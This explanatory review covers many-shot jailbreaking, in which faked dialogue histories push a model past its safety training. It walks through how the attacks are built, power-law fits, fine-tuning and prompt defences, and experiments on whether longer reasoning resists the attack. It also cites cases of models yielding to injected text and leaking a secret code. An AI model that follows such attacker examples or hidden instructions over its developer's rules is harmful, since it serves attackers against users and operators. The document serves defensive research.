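# Many-shot jailbreaking of reasoning models at different levels of reasoning effort

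## What a many-shot attack is and what reasoning effort changes

A many-shot attack is a way of making a language model misbehave by filling its prompt with examples of the misbehaviour. The attacker writes dozens or hundreds of short dialogues in which an assistant does the unwanted thing, adds the real request at the end, and sends everything as one prompt. The model often continues the pattern. When the unwanted behaviour is answering a request that the developer wants the model to refuse, the attack is a jailbreak, a technique that gets around a model's safeguards. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., NeurIPS 2024) measured the attack on models that answer straight away. Many newer models write out their reasoning first, and users can ask for more or less of it. How much that reasoning protects a model against many-shot attacks is still disputed.

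### Learning from the prompt

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The context window is the number of tokens a model can handle at once. A model can learn a task from examples alone within that window. For instance, after a few English words with their French translations, it will translate the next English word without being told to. This is called in-context learning. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes it as learning from examples in the context "without any weight updates". Weights are the numbers inside the model that training sets. Because in-context learning doesn't change them, its effect ends with the prompt.

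Safety training, unlike in-context learning, changes the model's weights. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further on dialogues, partly by having it imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and partly by rewarding the better of its own answers (reinforcement learning). Among other things, the model learns to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a weapon. A many-shot attack uses in-context learning to try to override this training, and the attacker can add as many examples as fit in the context window.

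A harmless version of the attack uses arithmetic. The prompt opens with a dialogue in which someone asks for 15 + 20 and the assistant answers 42. In the next dialogue, the question is 63 + 11 and the answer is again 42. Each invented question with its answer is one *shot*. The real question, 28 + 30, comes after two hundred shots, and the attack succeeds if the model follows the examples and answers 42 instead of 58. Arithmetic suits researchers because the outcome is unambiguous, whereas people may disagree about whether an answer to a harmful request gave real help.

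Anil and colleagues generated the dialogues for the harmful version with a "helpful-only" model, which its developer had trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. They shuffled the question-and-answer pairs, formatted them as an ordinary conversation between a user and the target model, and appended the request they wanted answered. On Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, the attack failed with five shots and worked consistently with 256. Its effectiveness grew with the number of shots, following a power law.

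In OpenAI's arithmetic experiments, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, 2025) placed the examples between two tags, instructed the model to ignore everything between them, and put the real problem after the closing tag. Each example contained a sum with a wrong answer and a few sentences meant to persuade the model that the user wanted 42. The plain jailbreak included neither this kind of persuasion nor an instruction to ignore the examples, a difference that matters when results from one attack are used as evidence about the other.

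### Why the attack arrived when it did

Researchers had already tried short versions of the attack, with a handful of harmful examples in the prompt, and safety-trained models mostly resisted them. Larger context windows then made much longer versions possible. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the company's plain-language account of the research, says that context windows held about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, roughly the length of a long essay, and that some models could take a million or more by the spring of 2024.

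The attack depends on a long context window. The longest prompts that Anil and colleagues built from harmful requests ran to nearly 70,000 tokens. If those prompts held the full 256 shots, each shot took around 270 tokens, and a 4,000-token window would have fit about fifteen. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, has a window of 4,096 tokens, which limited the number of shots the researchers could try on it. Developers could prevent the attack by going back to short windows, but customers want long ones for reading contracts and codebases, and in-context learning from hundreds of legitimate examples is also useful.

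The plain version of the attack also needs programming access. In a chat application, the user writes only their own messages, and the company's model writes the replies. Anthropic's application programming interface (API), which developers use to connect their software to its model Claude, keeps no memory of a conversation by default. The developer's software therefore sends the whole history with every request, and Anthropic tells developers that the earlier assistant messages need not have come from Claude. This has ordinary uses, such as showing the model a sample of the replies a business wants, but it also lets an outsider invent a history in which Claude has agreed to everything.

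An attacker may not need the official format for past turns, only enough space for text that looks like a series of exchanges. When Anil and colleagues replaced the usual speaker labels with "Question" and "Answer", the attack worked at least as well. In OpenAI's arithmetic tests, the examples sat inside a block of untrusted text, much as they might on a web page that a model reads for its user.

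### What happens between prompt and answer

A conventional language model starts its answer right after the prompt. If the prompt ends with a sum and the previous two hundred sums all had the answer 42, the first token of the reply already determines the answer. A reasoning model first generates a *reasoning trace*, in which it may break the problem into parts, try an approach, find a mistake and start again before producing the answer that the user sees. The trace enters the context window as the model writes it, so when the answer begins, the latest text in the window is the model's own working rather than the attacker's examples.

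Zaremba and colleagues print a trace that shows how extra reasoning can help. The prompt contained 22 shots that answered multiplication problems with 42, followed by the real problem, 66 × 53. The trace describes the pattern and considers 42 as the answer. It then returns to the instruction to ignore the tagged text, works through the multiplication and reaches the correct answer, 3,498. One trace is little evidence of how often this happens, and it may not faithfully record what caused the answer. It does illustrate the proposed mechanism, in which the model uses the extra text to restate the instruction and do the multiplication before answering.

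The models in those experiments were o1-preview and o1-mini, which OpenAI (2024) released that September as the first in a series trained to think longer before responding. The smaller o1-mini cost 80% less than o1-preview. OpenAI's *Deprecations* list gives shutdown dates of July 28, 2025, for o1-preview and October 27, 2025, for o1-mini, so outside researchers can no longer repeat the tests on the same models through OpenAI's API.

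When OpenAI released o1-preview, it reported that the model scored 84 out of 100 on one of its hardest jailbreaking tests, while GPT-4o, an earlier non-reasoning model, scored 22. The gap doesn't show how much the reasoning contributed, because OpenAI had also introduced a new kind of safety training that taught the models to reason about its rules. A cleaner test would vary only the amount of reasoning and keep the model's weights and the attack fixed.

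### Effort requested and compute spent

An effort setting is the usual way to vary how much a model reasons. In December 2024, OpenAI released the full o1 model to developers with a parameter that it said would control how long the model thinks before answering (OpenAI, 2024). The company's current models accept up to seven levels, from "none" to "max", though not every model supports all of them. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, Anthropic's Claude also has an effort level, and Google's Gemini has a thinking level.

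An effort setting influences how much computation a model uses to produce an answer, but does not fix the amount. This computation is called inference-time compute, and researchers usually approximate it by counting the tokens in the reasoning trace. OpenAI now says only that the parameter "guides" the model, which uses fewer tokens on simple tasks at any effort level. A single response may use a few hundred reasoning tokens or tens of thousands, and the API reports the number separately. Anthropic's developer guide *Steering thinking* similarly describes effort as optional guidance and says that Claude determines whether to think and how much.

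Changing the effort setting can leave the length of a model's reasoning almost unchanged. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) tested two open OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on six kinds of reasoning problem at low, medium and high effort. On arithmetic, the traces were about as long at high effort as at low effort. Hu and Wang concluded that the setting acts as an upper limit, which easy sums never come near. Anyone who ran the "42" attack on these models at two effort levels might therefore be comparing two conditions that are effectively the same.

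Newer models do not all behave like this. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on mathematics, science questions, programming and work in a computer terminal. On tasks that a model solved at every level, and so did not need extra effort, the highest level cost up to 42 times as many dollars as the lowest. To them, effort looked more like a multiplier than a limit. Their figure includes long tasks on which a model took more steps as well as reasoning more at each step, so it does not contradict Hu and Wang's result for short sums. But the effect of a setting has to be measured for each model and task, and experiments should report that measurement along with the requested level.

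Sorting answers by the compute used can also mislead, because a model may write a long trace when the problem is hard or when the attack has disrupted its reasoning. An experimenter can randomly assign the effort setting but not the length of the trace.

### Two ways to measure success

The more intuitive measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of sampled answers that meet the attacker's goal. If a researcher gives a model 20 attacked sums, samples ten answers to each, and gets "42" in 30 of the 200 answers, the rate is 15%. Sums can be scored by checking whether the answer is "42", but a person or program has to judge the answers to harmful requests. Anil and colleagues used a classifier, a program that sorts refusals from compliant replies.

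Success rates near zero are poor at revealing small changes. If extra shots double the chance of a "42" from 0.1% to 0.2%, a test of 200 answers would most likely show no successes either before or after the change. *Negative log-likelihood* can register the difference. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular answer, so a lower value means a more likely answer. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.1% gives 6.9, 0.2% gives 6.2, and 50% gives 0.7. Anil and colleagues used this measure for their power law because it can show an attack getting stronger long before it starts to succeed.

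Negative log-likelihood measures the probability of only one exact wording of an answer. Because the token probabilities multiply, long answers get large values even when the model is likely to comply with the request. An answer of 300 tokens, each with a 50% chance, has a value of about 208. The change in the value as shots are added is therefore more informative than the value itself. Researchers also need access to the model's probabilities, and Anil and colleagues had to leave out Google DeepMind's models because they lacked that access.

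Reasoning models add a further difficulty, because the probability of the final answer depends on the trace before it. To estimate the overall probability, a researcher would have to sample many traces and average over them, and OpenAI's API does not return the text of its models' traces. The best-known evidence on models without reasoning is in negative log-likelihoods, while the best-known evidence on reasoning models, from Zaremba and colleagues, is in success rates, which are less sensitive. If an attack's negative log-likelihood fell from 12 to 8, the attack would become more than fifty times more likely to work, but its chance of success would still be about 0.03%, which a table of success rates would show as zero.

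More reasoning could affect a many-shot attack in three ways, two of which can look alike in a small experiment. It might *break* the pattern, so that at a given effort the success rate stays below some low ceiling however many shots the attacker adds. It might only *delay* the pattern, so that the attacker needs more shots but eventually succeeds. Or it might make little difference, with the outcome depending on the model's training and on what the attacker asks for.

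## The power law found on models that answer without reasoning

To judge how reasoning affects a many-shot attack, researchers need to know how the attack performs without it. Anil and colleagues measured this baseline on five models: Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and the small open model Mistral 7B. All five are long out of date, but the curve that fits their behaviour still gives "breaking" and "delaying" a precise meaning.

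### How success grew with the number of shots

The researchers tried to elicit three kinds of bad behaviour. The first test used harmful requests in four categories: violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods. The second used yes-or-no questions from a personality test, where the attacker wanted the answers a psychopath or narcissist would give. In the third, the users' messages were innocent (one user wanted to buy a guitar), and the attacker wanted the model to reply with insults. Most runs used Claude 2.0, and the comparison between all five models covered only the personality questions.

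On those questions, about 128 shots were enough to bring the attack's success rate close to 100% on every model. Claude 2.0 produced insults more than half the time after about eight shots, and more than 90% of the time after 256.

Harmful requests needed longer prompts to succeed. With eight shots, the success rate was about 1% or lower in all four categories. It ranged from 4% to 18% with 32 shots and from 29% to 64% with 128. At 205 shots it reached 73% for deception but only 39% for violent or hateful content. The rate was still rising in the longest prompts. The paper's summary that 256 shots work consistently is a little overstated for these requests, since most of the violent or hateful ones still failed at 205.

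A separate group within the same team repeated the experiment with its own code on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. With 128 shots, the attack worked on Claude 2.0 31% of the time, compared with 2% for the best of the other attacks that HarmBench's creators had tried on that model. The pattern also appears in models newer than those of 2023. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) used the same benchmark with between 0 and 256 shots and found that the answers of unmodified models became more harmful as the shots increased.

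The 2026 experiments also showed that a model may echo harmful text from the prompt without answering the request when it breaks down under a very long attack. A judge that looks only for harmful content counts the echo as a successful attack, and so does a judge that looks for refusal phrases. Success rates from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable, even when the requests are identical.

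The attack's success also depends on which examples the prompt contains. Anil and colleagues asked for help with deception, and the attack failed when all the examples came from the discrimination category. It worked about as well as with matching examples when they drew from every category except deception. Extra shots also make the prompt longer, and *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) examines whether context length itself contributes to the attack's success.

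### The formula

Because success rates sit near zero for the first dozen shots, Anil and colleagues fitted their curve to the negative log-likelihood of the harmful answer, averaged over many prompts and requests:

expected negative log-likelihood = C · n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of shots. The intercept C sets how unlikely the harmful answer is at the start. With one shot, the value is C + K. The exponent α sets how fast additional shots make the harmful answer more likely. K is a floor that the curve approaches as the attacker adds shots but never crosses.

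If K is zero, the curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and its downward slope is α, which is why researchers often use "slope" and "exponent" interchangeably. If K is above zero, the line bends and levels off. Either way, the attacker has to multiply the number of shots to make steady progress. With an α of 0.5, quadrupling the shots halves the distance to the floor, whether from 4 shots to 16 or from 64 to 256.

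An invented model helps illustrate what the three parameters do. Suppose C is 8, α is 0.5 and K is 0, and the attacker wants to lower the negative log-likelihood to 1, which for a one-word answer is a probability of about 37%. The formula is then 8 divided by the square root of n, so the attacker needs 64 shots. The table compares this model with three defences, each of which changes one parameter.

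| | Value at 16 shots | At 64 | At 256 | At 4,096 | Shots needed to reach 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence (C = 8, α = 0.5, K = 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 64 |
| C doubled to 16 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 256 |
| α halved to 0.25 | 4 | 2.8 | 2 | 1 | 4,096 |
| K raised to 2 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | never |

At 16 shots, each of the three defences raises the value from 2 to 4, which cuts the probability of the harmful answer from about 14% to 2%. A researcher who tested only at 16 shots would have no reason to prefer one to another. At 4,096 shots, the probability is 78% with the doubled C, 37% with the halved α and 12% with the raised K.

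A defence *delays* the pattern if it leaves K low and either raises C or lowers α without bringing it to zero. The number of shots the attacker needs is C/(target − K) raised to the power 1/α, so the increase depends heavily on α. Doubling C multiplies the number of shots by four when α is 0.5 and by sixteen when α is 0.25.

A defence *breaks* the pattern if it raises K enough to keep the harmful answer improbable at any number of shots, or if it brings α to zero while the answer is still improbable, so that extra shots have no effect. The K of 2 in the table would break the pattern only weakly, because it allows success rates of up to about 14%. K would have to be at least 4.6 to keep the probability of a one-word answer below 1%.

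The mathematical distinction can matter less in practice, because every model has a limited context window. At around 270 tokens per shot, as the prompts of Anil and colleagues imply, 4,096 shots would take up 1.1 million tokens, slightly more than a million-token window can hold. With an α of 0.1, the hypothetical attacker would need about a billion shots. Such a defence only raises the number of shots needed, but no current attacker could fit that many in a prompt. A defence that only doubles C gives much less protection, because 256 shots already fit in the context windows of 2023.

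K is also hard to interpret for long answers, which have high negative log-likelihoods even when the model is likely to comply. In the tests on harmful requests, negative log-likelihoods were still in the hundreds at 64 shots, although the attack already succeeded 14% to 37% of the time, so a K of 300 would not mean that the attack fails. For a short answer such as "yes", "no" or "42", K translates directly into a ceiling on success. This is another reason why results on arithmetic are easier to interpret than results on harmful requests.

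### A general pattern of learning from examples

Anil and colleagues also tested the base model that Anthropic trained further to make Claude 2.0 on six ordinary question-answering datasets, including logic, trivia and common sense. The negative log-likelihood of the desired answers again fell along power laws. This suggests that the attack works through ordinary in-context learning, which would make it hard to fix, because suppressing the mechanism behind it might also damage the model's ability to learn from legitimate examples.

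The paper's appendix gives a simplified model of in-context learning that could explain the power law. One component of the network averages the information from all the shots and passes the average to the layers that produce the answer. Each shot is a noisy sample of the behaviour on display, so the average becomes less noisy as shots are added. The expected success rate approaches its limit with a gap proportional to 1/n, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. The limit depends on what the later layers do with a noise-free average, and it could be 100% or close to zero. A power law in the number of shots is therefore compatible with a low ceiling, and its shape alone doesn't show that enough shots will always succeed. Anil and colleagues left testing this mechanism in real models to later work.

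Larger models tended to learn faster from the shots. Across five sizes of model from the Claude 2.0 family, the bigger ones had larger exponents and needed fewer shots to reach a given chance of success. The paper's appendix reports a different result for an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters. On questions about common misconceptions and on school mathematics problems, size changed only the level that the curve approached, not the exponent. This pattern did not hold for the personality questions, so the relation between size and exponent seems to vary with the task.

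Other curves fit the data about as well as the power law. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) compared four formulas in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, using seven models from the Gemma and Llama families with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They filled the context windows with examples from reasoning tests, personality tests and HarmBench. The formulas' average errors ranged from 0.160 to 0.168 on a normalised scale, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

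Their own formula treats the model as a Bayesian learner that starts with odds on each explanation of what it is reading and updates them with every example. In a many-shot attack, one explanation is that the assistant in the dialogue refuses harmful requests, and another is that it complies. If the odds on the compliant assistant start at 1 to 1,000 and each shot doubles them, they are even after about ten shots. If safety training makes the starting odds a thousand times lower, the attacker needs about twenty shots to reach even odds.

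In that example, training has doubled the starting negative log-likelihood, from about 7 to 14, and the attacker needs twice as many shots. Under a power law with an α of 0.5, the same doubling would mean the attacker needs four times as many. Both formulas describe a delay, but they differ on how many extra shots the attacker needs, and the difference grows the further ahead they forecast. To see which formula forecasts best, Arora and colleagues trained small models on artificial data, fitted each curve to the first 5% of the points and predicted the rest. The Bayesian curve had an error of 0.049 and the power law 0.062. Exact numbers projected far beyond the tested range deserve little trust.

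### What safety training changed

Claude 2.0 had already been through safety training when the attack succeeded, so more safety training was the obvious remedy. Anil and colleagues tracked the parameters of the power law during both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. As training went on, the negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer rose, so the model became more resistant to prompts with few examples. In the table's notation, training raised C but did not change the exponent α.

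Reinforcement learning can also make a model's word choices less random, which could in principle have inflated the measurements. The researchers checked this by varying the temperature, a setting that controls how random those choices are. The effect was small compared with the rise they had seen during training.

They then trained models on the attack itself. The supervised version used prompts with one to ten shots, in every combination of harmless and harmful questions and answers, and always ended with a harmless reply. The researchers tested the model with up to 30 shots after up to about a billion tokens of this training. The reinforcement learning version trained a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family on many-shot prompts and penalized harmful answers. Both versions again raised the starting resistance but left the exponent largely unaffected, and K did not change significantly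 either.

In Anthropic's plain-language account, Anil and colleagues wrote that this kind of training "merely delayed the jailbreak". A delay may be enough for a model with a short context window, but an attacker can shorten the delay. Combining the many-shot attack with another known jailbreak made harmful answers more likely at every prompt length tested. The combination lowered C, which this kind of training raises.

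Arora and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which had only learned to predict text, with the version Meta had trained to follow instructions. The instruction training lowered the initial probability of unsafe behaviour but did not stop the model from picking that behaviour up again from examples. With enough shots, the probability rose until it levelled off near 1.

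Their experiments on small artificial models were more encouraging. Light fine-tuning mostly shifted the starting odds. Beyond a certain amount of training, those odds moved abruptly towards the favoured behaviour, and the models also gave lower probabilities to examples of the behaviour the researchers wanted to suppress. Larger models needed more training to reach that point. Arora and colleagues suggested that developers may do too little instruction training relative to the initial training that teaches a model to predict text.

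Anil and colleagues published their 2024 curves without error bars, explaining that they preferred to show the same trend on many datasets rather than measure one precisely. They could therefore have missed a small change in the exponent. They also claimed only that the versions of fine-tuning they tried had failed, not that fine-tuning could never work.

### Fine-tuning that flattened the slope

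Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) reported in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* that their fine-tuning did change the exponent. Nina Panickssery had also worked on the 2024 paper. The 2025 experiments used the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, the model in which Arora and colleagues had found that only the starting odds had moved.

Ackerman and Panickssery combined two defences, input sanitization and fine-tuning. Input sanitization, the simpler of the two, removes the special markers that show a model who is speaking. An attacker can no longer pass off invented replies as the model's own, and has to make up substitute labels. For fine-tuning, they used about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot attacks that ended with a refusal or a polite reply, and half of those attacks used made-up labels. The rest were ordinary conversations and number puzzles, which they included to preserve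 the model's normal abilities.

In tests with up to 48 shots, two AI judges rated only 3% to 4% of the original model's replies to the insult attack as appropriate. After fine-tuning, they rated 97% to 100% as appropriate. On the set of harmful requests where the original model had done worst, the share of appropriate replies rose from about 55% to 98%.

The slope also changed. On three of the four datasets, the fine-tuned model's line was flat or sloped slightly upwards, so additional shots no longer made the harmful answer more likely. On the fourth, which contained harmful requests similar to some of the training examples, the line still sloped downwards, though less steeply than before. Ackerman and Panickssery extended this line and estimated that the attack would start to work again at roughly 256 shots, or about 32,000 tokens. They could not test this estimate because they worked within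 a context window of 8,192 tokens.

They attributed the difference from the earlier result mainly to the made-up labels in their training data. Without examples that used these labels, the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. They also suspected that input sanitization helped partly because the model was weak. With 8 billion parameters, it may have failed to recognise text with unfamiliar labels as a conversation, which a larger model might manage to do.

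The range of attack lengths used in training may matter just as much. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks of up to ten shots and tested on attacks three times as long. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks with between 8 and about 50 shots, or 65 for insults, and their tests stopped at 48. Their tests included new requests, some from datasets not used in training, but no attacks longer than those in training. The flat lines show that fine-tuning can remove the effect of additional shots within the range it covers. These experiments leave open whether the effect returns at 500 shots, and so whether fine-tuning breaks the power law or only delays its effect to higher shot counts.

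This fine-tuning seems to do little damage to the model's other abilities. The model still learned a new task from examples in the prompt as well as before, and it refused fewer harmless requests that looked dangerous. Its ordinary conversation got slightly worse. In long, friendly chats, the judges preferred the original model's replies by about 52% to 23% or more. One variation flattened the slopes further, but it rewarded the model for predicting the invented assistant's harmful replies, and Ackerman and Panickssery dropped it as too dangerous.

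The 2025 result revises part of the 2024 conclusion by showing that fine-tuning can change the exponent, at least in a small model and with fewer than 50 shots. But neither study showed a model that resisted hundreds of shots because of its training.

### Warnings and refusals in the prompt

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and edit the prompt before the model processes it. Anil and colleagues tried two such defences on Claude 2.0, against attacks of 8 to 205 shots. At 205 shots, the undefended model gave harmful answers 61% of the time.

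One defence placed 20 examples of refusals before the attack, but this reduced the success rate only to 54%. The researchers thought more refusals might help, but considered it impractical for a developer to match the length of every attack. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) instead relies on one safety example at the end of the prompt.

The other defence put a written warning before the attack and a short reminder after the final request. It cut the success rate to 2% and kept it low at every attack length tested. The warning described the question as a possible trick and included the instruction to "reflect before you answer the question". Claude 2.0 had no separate reasoning trace, so any reflection had to happen in the answer itself or in the computation behind each token. The experiment didn't separate the effect of the warning's content from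 the effect of placing the reminder after all the examples. Anil and colleagues also didn't measure how often the warning made the model refuse legitimate requests.

For this defence they reported only success rates, not power-law parameters. A rate of 2% at 205 shots could mean that the defence puts a low ceiling on the attack's success rate, or that it greatly delays the attack, which would then recover at 1,000 or 2,000 shots. The same doubt applies to the success rates published for reasoning models.

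## The case that enough reasoning defeats the attack

Zaremba and colleagues found that, on arithmetic, a many-shot attack of any given length works less often when the model reasons for longer, and that its success rate approaches zero. They got this result without training the models, o1-preview and o1-mini, to resist the attack or describing it to them. Developers usually harden a model by training it on known attacks, which leaves it exposed to new ones. If more reasoning defeats many-shot attacks in general, developers could prepare for unknown attacks as well, and could reserve the longest reasoning for situations where a mistake would do the most harm.

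### Nine versions of one attack

Freeman, Culp and colleagues (2023) had already used sums to test robustness in *Frontier Language Models are not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic*. They inserted misleading passages into sums as simple as 2 + 2 and easily found passages that made every model they tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, answer incorrectly. Steering a model to one particular wrong answer was almost as easy as causing any error, and larger models did not seem to resist better. Reinforcement learning against the attacks helped, as did letting a model revise its answer, which is a crude way of using more computation, but neither made the models fully robust.

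Zaremba and colleagues tested three attacker goals on each of three tasks: addition, multiplication and problems from MATH, a public collection of harder mathematics questions. The attacker wanted the model to give 42, the right answer plus 1, or the right answer times 7. The paper's captions mention four-digit numbers, but the printed problems use two-digit numbers.

| Task | Printed example | Right answer | Goal "42" | Goal "plus 1" | Goal "times 7" |
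|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 74 + 98 | 172 | 42 | 173 | 1,204 |
| Multiplication | 72 × 77 | 5,544 | 42 | 5,545 | 38,808 |
| MATH | Simplify √(30 · 21 · 70) | 210 | 42 | 211 | 1,470 |

In all nine versions, the attacker's examples filled the space between the two tags, and the model had instructions to ignore the text there. The attacker could write anything in that space except the closing tag, so they could not end it early and pass off further text as the user's.

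Of the three goals, answering 42 only requires the model to copy that number. The other two require it to solve the problem correctly and then alter the result. In one of the attacker's examples, the apparent answer is 149 but the final answer is given as 150.

### Reading the heat maps

The results appear as nine coloured maps for each model. The horizontal axis shows the compute the model spent on reasoning, on a logarithmic scale, and the vertical axis shows the length of the attack in tokens. Colour shows the attack success rate, and grey marks areas with too few samples.

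As the attacker adds examples and the model's reasoning stays the same (moving up a map), the attack succeeds more often, so o1-mini and o1-preview were still open to in-context learning from the attacker's examples. When the model reasons for longer against a fixed attack (moving right), the success rate falls towards zero on all nine maps, for both models, although on some it rises first.

The optimistic view rests on what happens to a fixed attack as reasoning compute increases. Whether reasoning breaks the pattern of longer attacks succeeding more often depends on what happens as the attack gets longer at a fixed level of compute. Even if enough compute could defeat any given attack, a longer attack could still succeed at each level of compute. A defender of the optimistic view can answer that a practical amount of reasoning only has to defeat the attacks that fit in the context window.

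The maps show the direction of the effect better than its size, because the paper's text gives no success rates for the individual arithmetic tests.

### When a little reasoning helps the attacker

The maps for the times-7 goal contain an exception. The attack fails when the model does very little reasoning. Its success rate rises as the model reasons more, then falls towards zero as in the other maps.

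Zaremba and colleagues think the model at first lacks the computation to follow the attacker's pattern. To give 38,808 as the answer to 72 × 77, it has to find the correct product, 5,544, and multiply that by 7. If it can't find the correct product, it can't give the attacker's answer. They made the same point about the plus-1 goal in OpenAI's summary of the work.

A low success rate at the left edge of these maps therefore doesn't show that the model is safe. The researchers counted only the answer the attacker wanted, so a multiplication error counts as a failed attack even though the user gets a wrong number. The rise in success rate also complicates any plan to defend a model with slightly more reasoning, because over part of the range the extra reasoning helps the attacker. The claim that enough reasoning defeats the attack is about amounts well beyond that range.

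### A test without the marked span

Zaremba and colleagues also ran the many-shot attack on a less artificial task than arithmetic preceded by a block of text to ignore. They used an internal OpenAI test of whether a model obeys certain rules from the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. They chose rules whose violations are easy to recognise. The attacker could send the model any text, rather than only filling a marked span.

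The rule-following test is closer to an ordinary jailbreak than the arithmetic tests are, so it could have been the best evidence that enough reasoning defeats the attack, but it is also the least documented. The researchers published a heat map of success rates but gave no figures in the text and did not discuss the result. They count rule following among the unambiguous tasks, for which they report that attacks succeed less often as compute increases. Outsiders can't repeat the test or check which rules it covers, so it somewhat broadens the evidence from arithmetic but does little to strengthen it.

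### One trace, step by step

The 22-shot trace for 66 × 53 ends with the correct answer, but the reasoning is less steady than that result suggests.

The model first sets the goal of finding the best answer that OpenAI's policies allow. It describes the marked span as a series of multiplication problems, each followed by text urging the answer 42, and notes its instructions to ignore all of it. It then identifies the one line after the span as the real problem, which gives it everything it needs to answer.

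The model's reasoning starts with whether to answer 42, before any multiplication. It copies out the persuasive text from the examples, including the false claim that the user asked for 42, and concludes that 42 is the desired answer whatever the numbers are. It then returns to the instruction, treats the last question independently, and multiplies in four parts to get 3,498.

The model finds the right reading, abandons it and then returns to it. If the reasoning had stopped in the middle, the answer might well have been 42. Longer reasoning gives the model more chances to return to the instruction, but also more chances to copy out the attacker's text.

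Good reasoning doesn't guarantee a good answer, either. In another trace that Zaremba and colleagues printed, the model solves an algebra problem correctly, repeats that it must ignore the span, and reaches 259, but then gives 42 as its final answer. That attack used specially optimised numerical inputs, which an attacker can't submit through a normal API, but a similar failure can happen with ordinary text. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) describes a model that noted in its reasoning that a secret code must not appear in the response, then included the code anyway.

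### The argument and its premises

Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions that a model must meet to respond safely under attack. The table compares how these conditions hold in the arithmetic test and in a plain many-shot jailbreak.

| Condition | Arithmetic test | Plain many-shot jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| The model can separate the parts of its context, such as data and instructions | Tags mark the untrusted text | The examples look like earlier turns of the conversation |
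| Safety rules exist that settle what to do | One short instruction | The developer's policy on harmful requests |
| The model knows the rules | The instruction is in the prompt | The model relies on what it learned in training |
| The model can apply the rules to unfamiliar cases | Left to the model | Left to the model |

They claim that compute helps only with the last condition, applying a known rule to an unfamiliar case. They compare the model to a judge, who can reach better decisions with more time to think but does not write the law. Their experiments test the model on rules that leave no room for dispute.

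The optimistic argument starts from this design. Because the prompt supplies the rule and marks the text it covers, a model that answers 42 has most likely failed to apply the rule. Applying a rule to a strange case is a reasoning problem, and models solve reasoning problems better when they have more compute. More compute protected the o1 models from the attack, and it also improves their ordinary mathematics. Once the model has worked out that the examples are irrelevant, a thousand of them should matter no more than ten. Enough reasoning should therefore defeat the attack whenever the model knows a clear rule and can tell what it covers, provided the attacker can't cut the reasoning short.

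Results from other attacks in the same paper support the idea that the benefit is general. One attack used an automated attacker that learned from its failures and had up to 25 attempts at each problem. Its success rate on the arithmetic tasks also fell as compute grew. Another hid instructions in web pages the model read to answer a question, and more compute reduced the success rate to zero in most settings. In a more complex browsing test, repeating the hidden instruction up to 256 times did not make it much more effective. The researchers suggest that the messages between the last web page and the answer may have weakened the instruction, so the result may be partly due to the layout of the conversation, not just to reasoning.

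*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence. The researchers tested 12 open reasoning models and directly controlled how long each one reasoned. They made a model answer when it reached its token budget, and if it tried to stop early, they added the word "Wait" to keep it reasoning. This let them vary the length of reasoning without changing the weights or relying on an effort setting.

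In one test, each prompt contained a main instruction and some text with an unrelated instruction hidden in it, and told the model not to follow any instruction in the text. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of the hidden instructions with 100 reasoning tokens and about 75% with 16,000. The rate at which it protected a secret key from users who tried to extract it rose from around 60% to 80%. Wu and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to the explicit instructions in their prompts, which longer reasoning allowed the models to recognise and follow. That fits the claim that compute helps a model apply a rule it has been given.

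None of these were many-shot attacks, and about a quarter of the hidden instructions still worked on QwQ-32B at the largest reasoning budget. The study supports OpenAI's finding that attacks succeed less often with more reasoning, but it does not show success falling to nearly zero.

### Why familiar parts might matter

Reasoning protected the o1 models much better against text attacks than against doctored images. Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 that accepts pictures, using images altered to make models misclassify them. The attack's success rate fell only from 46% to 39% as compute rose to its highest level, according to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2026), which tries to explain why reasoning helped less against images.

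McDonald and colleagues propose that extra compute helps more when the parts of the attacked input resemble the model's training data. They observe that defences based on reasoning depend on an instruction to resist the attacker, such as the instruction to ignore the marked span, which they call a security specification. A model can enforce it only if it can still interpret the input well enough to follow instructions. When the input is new to the model, this requires compositional generalisation, which means making sense of an unfamiliar whole from familiar parts.

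This would explain the arithmetic results quite well. A prompt with 200 false sums consists of ordinary numbers, tags and English sentences, so a model can read all of it and work out which part to ignore. But when an attack alters an image, it corrupts the input itself, and reasoning can't restore what the model failed to see.

McDonald and colleagues tested the idea on three versions of LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images. The versions had no, light or heavy training on altered images. The attacker changed an image step by step until the model gave a wrong answer the attacker had chosen about an object in it. As a defence, the prompt correctly described the object and told the model to trust the description over the picture. The researchers repeated the description up to five times as a simple way to use more compute.

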